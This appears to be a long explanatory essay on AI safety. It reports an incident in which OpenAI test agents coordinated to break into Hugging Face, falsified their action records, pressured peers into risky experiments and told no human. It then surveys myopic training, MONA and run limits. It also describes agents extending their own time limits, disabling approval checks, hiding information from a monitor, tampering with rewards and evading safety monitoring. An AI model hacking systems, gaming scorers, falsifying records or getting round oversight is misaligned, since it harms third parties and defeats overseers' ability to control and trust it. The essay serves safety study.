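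OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of these agents in parallel, starting on 7 July. It gave them different budgets, and many could run for several days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from hacking, because it wanted to measure hacking ability.

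About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week through a service they all used to install software. They broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and flaws in its systems, and falsified the records of some of their own actions.

In late June, agents had already gained administrator access to the same kind of service and were leaving each other messages there. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased those messages. The new agents had their own message board within 20 hours of starting. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

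### From the first message to the lockout

The main board began when an agent that had spent seven hours on a task and concluded it was impossible asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 17:00 | Some agents start using an earlier, less popular board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
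| 9 July, morning | A new agent with a large budget starts to coordinate the others |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working credentials for Hugging Face |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets data out of a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 12:00 | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment |
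| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers 65 hours after the first message, but the project didn't depend on any single agent lasting that long. The board's founder soon met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on its notes. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents delegated the work further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

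Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions during the attack, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*. If that count is complete, the agents averaged about 24 actions each, which would fit easily into a short episode.

Most of the agents in the attack had already stopped when Hugging Face locked the rest out. All eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not expected to run out of budget, but nobody has explained what happened. The investigators also don't know whether the agents would have reached their goal.

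80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that after the lockout, between 13 and 19 July, agents in a separate test found keys that the first group had left behind. These agents had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, but they used the keys to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. That set off an alarm on 19 July and led OpenAI to discover the earlier attack. The second group could benefit from the first group's work without any agreement between them.

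### A check that did not exist

Early reports said the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Obsolete summarises OpenAI's first account, in which the models broke in and obtained the answer key. Platformer later corrected its own reporting about the motive, because the agents could already work out the answer to any ExploitGym task before the attack began.

They didn't simply hand in those answers, because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked, to fool it or tamper with it. They hoped that Hugging Face held other agents' attempts at the test, which might show how scoring worked.

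OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the answer it already had. A model acts on what it believes about scoring, just as it acts on what it believes about episode length. Because the agents wrongly believed the scorer was stricter, they did much more harm than a successful cheat would have done.

To find out why agents joined, METR had AI models read the records of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and sort the agents' stated reasons. An agent could have several reasons.

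| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Get credentials or computers that all could use | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Replace or restart the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

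Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other attempts was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check this sorting of motives carefully. They also say that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped only to find something interesting for the board.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, the agents wanted to know what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer, but by then that agent had stopped running. A volunteer could arrange beforehand for the information to reach the others. A mistake could disrupt the scoring and fail the volunteer's task, and the volunteer would never see the result.

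In another experiment, a volunteer tried to bring down the program it was supposed to attack, hoping that an easier version made by the group would take its place. If the replacement failed, the volunteer could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. One agent received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". It agreed, partly because it thought it already had no chance of succeeding. It was, in the agents' term, "poisoned", meaning that it had seen a computed answer and believed the scorer would find this in its record.

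The coordinator appointed agents with long runs ahead of them as recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to volunteer. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it was poisoned and so had nothing to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the agent admitted that it did not want to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the value to others were more important. It seems to have run the experiment, though METR could not confirm this.

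An agent with a very large budget left also gave in to pressure to end its run early, reasoning that its own chance of success might already be close to zero. Other volunteers lost their runs. One tried an action that might crash its computer and promised to report back, but its record ends just after the attempt. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to try the same action.

Some agents refused to take the risk. The agent that first suggested sending back information about the scorer removed its own device minutes before submitting its answer. It estimated that the device had at least a 10% chance of ruining its submission and less than a 5% chance of being useful.

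A small concern for other agents is enough to explain why some volunteered. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing and would lose it by volunteering, but the result would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, adding three passes on average. A pure reward seeker would refuse because it would lose 0.05 and gain nothing, while an agent that values another agent's pass at 2% of its own would accept because 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. A pure reward seeker with no chance of passing would be indifferent, since volunteering would neither help nor hurt it.

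The recruiters therefore chose the agents that were easiest to persuade. Expected favours can't explain why those agents agreed, because an agent about to stop has no time left to receive any. The limited budgets kept each agent's run short, but they also gave the group a steady supply of members with little to lose.

### Reward seeking or helping peers

The agents' goals fit reward seeking. Almost every agent in the sample wanted to learn about the scorer, and agents tended to prefer work that would help with their own tasks. At least 20% wanted to tamper with the records of their actions, and in the cases METR saw, whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. The agents seldom thought about hiding from people, and they tried to get around security checks mostly when a check blocked their next step. A schemer that wanted power in ten years would have had a strong reason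 to hide the attack from people, while a model that cares only about its score would have much less reason to do so if it expected the score to be final before anybody investigated.

These facts also fit a model that tries very hard to finish whatever task it has. An agent that wanted the flag for the user's sake might also have asked other agents for help. However, the instructions said that an agent would fail unless it used the specified flaw, and the agents put a lot of work into faking that they had used it. That suggests they cared more about passing than about doing what the user had asked.

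Other behaviour does not fit a reward seeker that cares only about its own score. Agents freely posted discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. The investigators found only a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for help. They noticed no agents that focused on their own tasks while trying to get others to do the general work, though a selfish agent among hundreds could easily have done this.

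The agents' reasoning suggests that some understood their scores were separate. One asked itself whether another agent's success would improve its own score, then said that helping would be altruistic. It would have had no need to call its help altruistic if it had believed the group shared one score. Another agent worried that it would be unfair to keep a discovery from agents with their own deadlines.

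Agents also joined partly because of the example and pressure of others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it quickly. Many knew that Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns sometimes changed what agents did. One agent decided not to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (getting access by deceiving people), and the third agent obeyed.

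### Nobody told a human

If reward seekers are as selfish as Mallen expects, one might think at least one of the agents would have reported the others. METR searched the records for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them tried to. Some thought that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no user to report to. Some raised their concern on the message board instead and treated the board as the authority.

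None of the roughly 1,200 agents made a report. If they had decided independently, this would mean that each probably had less than a 0.25% chance of reporting. But they were influencing one another, so the figure is only a rough guide.

This is weak evidence against Mallen's prediction, because he expects a reward seeker to report others only when this raises its own reward. OpenAI had not offered the agents anything for a report, and a report might have ended the reporter's run. The attack also did not test his proposal to use one copy of a reward seeker to monitor another, which depends on rewarding the monitor for what it finds. The attack does show that a developer can't rely on selfishness to make agents report each other when they have no reward for reporting and no obvious way to do it.

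### What training may have taught them

One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain why they took part so readily. The investigators could not look into this because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They also note that the agents may have interpreted requests from the board as instructions.

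Several explanations remain possible. Training could have taught the agents that helping others raises their own reward, so that they behaved as if the group shared a score even when it did not. It could also have left a general habit of helping anyone who asks, or a small concern for other agents. To help separate these explanations, researchers could tell some agents that all the scores are separate and others that the group will get one score, then compare how many volunteer to help. When the scores are separate, helping should mostly stop if it was only a means to the agent's own reward, but continue if it came from a habit or a real concern for others.

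Nobody outside OpenAI could run that experiment with the July agents. The investigators had no access to the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers had none either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI also removed from the published report some details of how the model had been trained and used.

### The limits of the evidence

Ajeya Cotra and another METR employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. METR estimates that these cover slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the main board. About 7% of the records contain actions that the agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but better falsification would have been harder to find.

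The investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators worry that this made the attackers look better coordinated, more impressive and better intentioned than they were. About 5% of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it cannot rule out having been misled by the model.

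This matters most for the evidence of altruism. Many of the accounts of volunteers came from summaries by these agents, which the investigators could not always check against the full record. The accounts describe individual cases and give no total, so it is hard to tell how common real sacrifice was among the 1,200 agents. The written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to motive, because a model can describe its behaviour as generous when it has another cause.

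OpenAI could remove any information that was not public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts METR marks. The investigators admit that some of their decisions about wording and cuts were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their claims.

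The agreed questions also left out whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Answers to both would help estimate what a group of reward seekers might do in deployment, where the agents could have money, customers' data or control of important systems.

### How close was this to a takeover?

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR or the other investigators, says the attack was far more serious than she expected. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known reward hack involved a single agent changing some tests or opening a file of answers. She thinks July's events were more than halfway from that kind of hack to a full AI takeover that would begin with control of the AI company itself.

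She is judging mainly by the agents' behaviour. More than a thousand of them worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs, and some tried to falsify records. She thinks another similar jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company and keep it running. She expects that the best agents will probably be able to do this within six months, though she does not predict a takeover by then. The hidden group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As companies and governments handed more work to AI, the group could eventually gain control of both.

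There is no agreed scale for checking whether July's events were more than halfway to a takeover. The later steps of a takeover also require a different motive. The July agents wanted to pass a test, and a reward seeker would have no use for a hidden group of copies after its score was final. Even the volunteers mostly helped agents running at the same time, and nothing in the investigation suggests they were planning months ahead.

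But an attack without a long-term motive can still leave something behind, such as the keys from the first group. A long-term motive also doesn't have to be common to matter. A few ambitious agents on a board like this one would have found hundreds of others already willing to accept assignments from strangers, and might not have needed to promise them any reward.

Cotra also notes that the agents made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been worried about human investigators instead of an automated scorer, and she is not sure that the next such group will leave as clear a record.

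## Training systems to look only a short way ahead

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could spend days working towards a score that would arrive only at the end. Some researchers would rather train "myopic" systems, whose reward depends only on what happens within a short span, so that such a plan could never raise their reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains the idea using dogs. A real dog that wants a treat plans ahead, for example by going into the room where its owner is. A very myopic dog would care only about the next treat, but Cohen thinks that in theory you could probably still teach it tricks.

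### A machine in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called boxed myopic AI. A computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer displays text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and assigns a reward of 0 to every remaining exchange.

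The machine chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can influence the outside world only through the operator, and all the rewards are final by the time he leaves. Taking over the world would therefore not increase its reward, even if it knew exactly how. The earlier argument about short episodes depended on gaining control taking longer than the episode. Here the door ensures that control would come too late to affect the rewards, even if the plan took only five minutes.

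This works only if nothing leaks out of the room. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the walls and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up, killing the operator. The researchers estimate that the operator's risk is well below a coal miner's, and they think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

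### What the theorem covers

The door makes the machine harmless only if the machine understands how its reward works, and it has to learn this from experience. Suppose the operator types a reward and the computer stores it in a memory cell. The machine might believe its reward is whatever the operator types, or whatever the cell contains. Both beliefs fit all its experience as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. A machine with the second belief might trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the cell.

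Cohen and colleagues try to rule out the second belief by favouring models of the world that need little memory while an episode is running. Each model ν starts with a weight of

$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}$$

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. A model in which outside events can change this episode's reward has to keep track of the outside world throughout the episode. A model in which only the room matters can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens.

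The researchers call the machine unambitious if it plans with a model in which its actions cannot change the current reward by way of the outside world. They prove that the probability that the machine eventually becomes and stays unambitious can be brought as close to 1 as desired by making β small enough. They also prove that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes while the machine learns.

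The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the models that the machine considers. Nobody could run such a machine, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Accurate models of the dangerous kind must also need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer tentative evidence for this from ten simulated control tasks, in which successful neural networks tended to be larger when the task had more to keep track of. Finally, the proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

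The safety result holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the machine takes to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues expect the machine to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans involving it. A language model would learn these things in the opposite order, because it is trained on a great deal of text about the world before its first episode.

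### What the machine could still do

The machine could answer questions, write arguments or propose research. For example, Cohen and colleagues expect that it could suggest groundbreaking cancer studies if the operator gave it enough data about the disease.

The machine would be trying to convince the operator, though, so its solutions would be correct only to the extent that he could tell correct ones from incorrect ones. They consider this failure safe enough to fix by trial and error. If a convincing solution turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go into the room and ask the machine for the best argument against its next proposal, which should help the team judge later ones. They worry more about blackmail, in which the machine threatens to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, but the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves.

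Even if an AI and its operator are kept in a closed room until the episode ends, the operator can still act on the AI's advice after leaving. An AI that cares only about the current episode has no reason to design a harmful drug, but it also has no reason to avoid one that looks good until the episode ends. Keeping the AI in a room without a network connection also rules out most of the work companies want from agents, such as running a shop or repairing a live payment system.

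### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that needs no sealed room. They work at Google DeepMind, and Rohin Shah is the senior author. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come after it. Under MONA, each step gets credit only for

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

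Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens next. To train a model this way, developers split each trajectory into one-step episodes, add $r^A$ to each step's immediate reward and run the usual updates.

MONA targets cheating in which an early step prepares a later one. Suppose a model writes ten tests for a program, then writes the program, and its score depends partly on how many of its own tests the program passes. Thorough tests and trivially easy tests both earn 0.1 for being correct. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests, earning 0.6, or all of the easy ones, earning 1. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total, which is 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for easy ones, so it strengthens the habit of writing easy tests. MONA credits that step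 with only 0.1 in either case, so the model gains nothing by writing tests that make the second step easier.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. After about 500 training steps, ordinary training had taught it to write the same easy test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

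The second experiment used invented loan applications. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, which matched the applicants' finances only 70% of the time. The model had to write a summary without the nationality, then decide from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

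The model given ordinary training scored above that limit. It never named a nationality, but it described the same finances more gloomily if the applicant was English, and later used that tone in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and was unaffected by the change.

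In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid the subject, so the penalty probably did not cause the concealment.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with a second box, then push both boxes in and score twice. When the agent was trained to look only one step ahead and the approval was accurate, it did the job properly. When it was trained to look further ahead, it learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, it had to be trained to look further ahead to do the job at all. If blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could be trained to look further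 ahead before it started cheating.

The researchers also started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so, which shows that the method can remove cheating a model has already learned. The test was favourable because they calculated the approval from an agent that already solved the task as intended. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, and none of the three experiments comes close to a task of 570 actions.

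Another experiment, on collusion, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and sometimes found ways to divide the auctions between them at very low prices. But they went back to competing even under ordinary training, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### The price of approval

MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer who cannot see why such a move is good will not approve it. The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems, in which developers can still mostly find and fix cheating.

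MONA is intended for more capable systems. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. The developer scans all outgoing code and penalises the agent when the scanner finds something malicious. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, it has no reason to compress the code, because compression doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

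The results depend heavily on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions. Approval based on honest predictions can have the same problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

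In the coding example, an overseer who perfectly predicted the final score would give 1 to the easy tests and 0.6 to the thorough ones, so MONA would teach the model to cheat just as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the overseer has ideal foresight, MONA finds the plan that earns the most reward. This helps performance, but if the reward is flawed, the best plan may be a cheat. The method is safe only if the overseer approves what seems like good work rather than what will score well.

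MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be safely shorter than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. That is hard to arrange for an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted the database with a single request.

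### A model that cares about one action

Mallen's essay for Redwood Research describes a "return-on-the-action seeker", a model that MONA might produce. A reward seeker chooses all its actions in an episode to raise the same score, but a return-on-the-action seeker chooses each action only to raise that action's return (the later rewards that training credits to it). It would not give up any of one action's return to raise the return of the next.

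The two models differ only when actions in the same episode get different credit. This can happen without MONA, because many training methods limit how strongly any one action can affect the update, which can give actions in the same episode slightly different incentives.

Mallen thinks the selfish version might be safer, because a model could hardly take over in one action, and one action leaves little room to work out a deal with its other actions. He suggests that developers could train such a model with MONA, then set the approval to zero for real work and tell the model they have done so. Each action's return would then equal the final score, so the model's actions would work together and it should be as useful as a reward seeker.

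That arrangement also gives the actions a shared interest in any plan that raises the final score, including seizing the grader. Their interests conflict only if one action gains control of the scoring and can reward itself without rewarding the rest. Earlier actions might expect this and refuse to help, but if there is still only one score, raising it rewards them all. Mallen takes little comfort from arguments that such cooperation would be difficult, because he considers them very fragile. He also finds this kind of model less plausible if each action is a single token, because there is then little computation for working out what would benefit that action.

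### Smaller tasks

A developer can also shorten the horizon by assigning smaller tasks, which makes takeover harder because the agent has fewer actions to do it in. Mallen's later piece for Redwood Research adds that a very ambitious assignment may itself lead an agent to adopt an ambitious goal, because it gives the agent permission to change a great deal.

Suppose a developer cuts the payment task into 57 jobs of ten actions and scores each job separately. An agent can't carry out much of a plan within one job. But somebody has to divide the work and combine the results, and if an agent does this, its episode lasts for the whole project. The jobs can also cause harm in combination, as in the attack on Hugging Face, where most agents seem to have done only a little.

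### Can short-sighted training produce a planner?

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) questions the value of such training. Farquhar and colleagues cite it for the risk that a model learns to optimise on its own while it works, even though training never rewarded long plans. For example, developers might give a model a stable character, and that character might pursue a cheat that MONA gave it no incentive to attempt. Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing the incentive does not guarantee good behaviour.

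An agent that looks less far ahead can sometimes earn more reward. In a small example from a paper by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. A short-sighted agent can therefore carry out a high-reward long-term plan without planning it. Farquhar and colleagues think a model is very unlikely to find a real long-term cheat this way, because outcomes that look good but aren't are hard to reach by accident.

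Another difficulty is that the overseer has to learn about a plan to judge it. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent plans a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer can't tell what the novel will do without reading it, but the propaganda may persuade him to approve it. If he rejects whatever he can't judge, the agent can take only actions with obvious and immediate benefits, which makes it less useful. MONA doesn't remove this problem, because the agent still gains by misleading the overseer within a single step.

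### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia* also distinguishes short-sighted training from a short-sighted model. For example, an agent might have a button that gives it 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. Training that counts only the current reward favours pressing it. An agent that leaves the button alone gives up reward now for more later, much as a schemer does when it behaves well in training.

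A clever agent might leave the button alone even if it cares only about the current episode. It could reason that the agent in the previous episode was a copy that thinks exactly as it does, so the copy probably made the same choice. Pressing would then probably leave it with 1 − 10 = −9, and refraining would probably leave it with 0.

Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth step, it expects to lose more than it gains by pressing. An agent that isn't sure whether it is in training or in deployment could reason in a similar way and decide to deceive its developers.

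A myopic agent can also have the wrong goal. For example, the goal "do not press the button" concerns only the present, so a myopic agent is not necessarily safe. The essay treats this case as unlikely to matter in practice.

One reader replied that the usual training methods teach reward seekers to betray their copies, so those trained on similar situations should press the button. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues support this for the simple policy-gradient method, but their Q-learning agents sometimes cooperated. The same reader remained worried about agents that suspect they are in a simulation. Such an agent may behave just like any other during training, so training would do little to correct it.

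The essay suggests building agents that always betray their copies and never doubt which copy they are. Boxed myopic AI might qualify because it plans with only the most probable model of the world. Another reader pointed out that this doesn't help if the AI thinks it is most probably in a simulation.

### Who would accept the cost?

If only one company adopted MONA, it would accept the method's drawbacks while its rivals trained on whole projects. Current methods, such as the one behind GLM-5.2, are instead moving towards a single score for very long runs. Mallen's essay for Redwood Research describes the pressure on a company that keeps finding signs of misalignment. The company can release the model anyway, train against the warning signs until they disappear, or fall behind.

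His idea of switching off the approval after training would reduce the loss in performance, if it works. The coding experiment also suggests that part of this loss isn't real, because the short-sighted model wrote better programs despite its lower score. But a company would need good separate tests to notice this, and it often lacks them for long projects.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen also argued, with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Testing such an agent would be either dangerous or uninformative, because an agent that recognised the test could behave well until it was over. A rule for everyone would also stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones, at least in countries that adopted it.

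Episode length would be a poor test of which systems such a rule covers. MONA trains on single steps, but the overseer's approval may account for years of consequences, like the reviewer's estimates for the payment system. A regulator would need to know what period the reward covers as well as when the model receives it.

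## Time limits, budget caps and resets

A developer who trains agents on whole projects can still limit each run without knowing what the agent wants. For the payment task, the developer might stop the agent after eight hours, cap its model output at $100, and give the next agent a clean copy of the code.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses a typical arrangement. Each agent has one graphics processor, a time budget and a budget for model use. The harness, the software that runs the agent, tracks both budgets and stops the run when either is used up.

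### Time limits

A time limit restricts how long agents run, but not how fast they act or how many there are. If faster computers let an agent act every five seconds instead of every 30, a one-hour limit allows 720 actions instead of 120.

Slow tools have the opposite effect. *Timely Machine* (2026) explains that when a model only writes text, a larger time budget amounts to a larger token budget. A model that uses tools also spends time waiting for them. If the payment system's tests take 20 minutes, an agent with eight hours can run them at most 24 times, and it may use few tokens while it waits.

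A time limit works well against plans that need many sequential steps. In the payroll example, an agent could find at most one credential an hour, so a one-hour limit gives a single agent no chance of finding three. But if each agent leaves notes for the next to continue from, 72 one-hour sessions have the same 70% chance of reaching payroll as one three-day run. The limit protects payroll only if the developer also clears the notes.

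A time limit also works only if everything the agent started, including subagents and background programs, stops when the agent does. Even then, the effects of the agent's actions remain, as with the outage at PocketOS.

### Budget caps

If output costs $20 per million tokens, a $100 cap allows 5 million tokens, enough for 10,000 actions of 500 tokens each. At the 2,000 tokens per action assumed for the payment task, the cap allows 2,500 actions, more than four times as many as that task needs.

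These figures leave out the cost of what the agent reads. An agent usually rereads much of its history before each action. If it reads 50,000 tokens each time at $2 per million, an action of 500 tokens costs 11 cents in total, and $100 buys only about 900 actions. If the provider charges a tenth as much for text it has already processed, $100 buys 5,000. A developer who sets a dollar cap may therefore know only roughly how many actions it allows.

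Developers also differ in what they count toward a budget. *Agent in a Bottle* gives each kind of token its own weight and includes the tokens used to run the agent itself. In one set-up in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), only the agent's own reasoning and code count, not the computer's replies. This is a reasonable way to teach concise work, but it would not limit how much of a customer database an agent could read.

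A budget cap limits harm well only if causing the harm takes many tokens. A single short action can start a program that makes thousands of changes, and Knight Capital's program made 4 million trades without using a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 24 actions each on its systems. At 500 tokens per action, that is 24 cents' worth of output per agent, though their reasoning and messages to one another would have cost much more. A cap on each agent also doesn't cap the group's total spending. If 1,200 agents may spend $100 each, the group can spend $120,000.

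### Resets

A reset returns the agent's workspace to its starting state, removing altered files, notes and running programs that one agent could otherwise leave for the next. Resets are the most direct way to stop agents from carrying out a three-day plan across 72 one-hour sessions.

But a reset affects only what is in the workspace. It doesn't recall messages, undo changes to outside systems or take back credentials the agent has copied elsewhere. In July, after OpenAI cleared a message board that agents had set up, new agents soon set up another, and agents in a later test used keys that this group had left behind.

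Losing a resource can also lead a persistent agent to search for a replacement. In a July case that OpenAI judged to be low severity, its long-running model detected that a computing resource had disappeared. It then logged in to the same user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines.

Resets can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, recommends keeping records of what agents did in storage where nobody can change them afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. This protects against tampering as well as accidental loss, which matters because the July agents had falsified some of their records.

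Clearing the workspace leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if training has rewarded a cheat, the model will bring the habit to every clean workspace. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reset of the model itself. In February, the company noticed that a model in training had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

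Going back to an earlier version of a model doesn't undo what the discarded version has already done. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output. If the model has written training data or graded other models, for example, developers may need to remove those effects too.

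### Agents that change their own limits

All three safeguards fail if the agent can alter them. An early example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own research projects, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in August 2024. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* reprints part of an Ars Technica report on the system. When its experiments exceeded the time limit in one test, it tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. In another test, it made a program restart itself repeatedly.

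The limit seems to have been part of the experiment code that the system was assigned to edit, and there is no sign that anyone had told it to leave the limit alone, so the case is weak evidence that the system wanted to escape control. It does show that when a limit is in code the agent is editing, the agent can easily treat it as part of the problem it is solving.

Agents today often work under some limits that they may change and others that they may not. In *Agent in a Bottle*, a command stops after 120 seconds by default, and the instructions tell the agent to set a longer time if it needs one. The harness enforces the overall time budget separately. An agent that learns to extend the 120-second limit whenever that helps could easily start extending limits that the developer meant to be fixed, if it had access to them.

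Later cases look more deliberate. OpenAI's long-running model once started a second coding agent with the usual approval checks switched off, though it could have done the job with them on. Anthropic tested a more extreme version by deliberately training a model on 80 of its own environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved as much. Developers most need to limit models that have learned to seek high scores, and this experiment suggests that those models are also more likely to try to get around the limits.

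One defence is to enforce the limit where the agent can't reach it. OpenAI now has a system called Control Room that can cut off a model's output. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it works on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't rely on each research task having its own working shutdown code. It stops the model from writing more, but a program the model had already started would have to be stopped separately.

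### Does the model know when its episode ends?

A harness can enforce a time or budget limit that the agent doesn't know about, but the limit shortens a reward-seeking agent's plans only if the agent believes its score will be final when the limit is reached.

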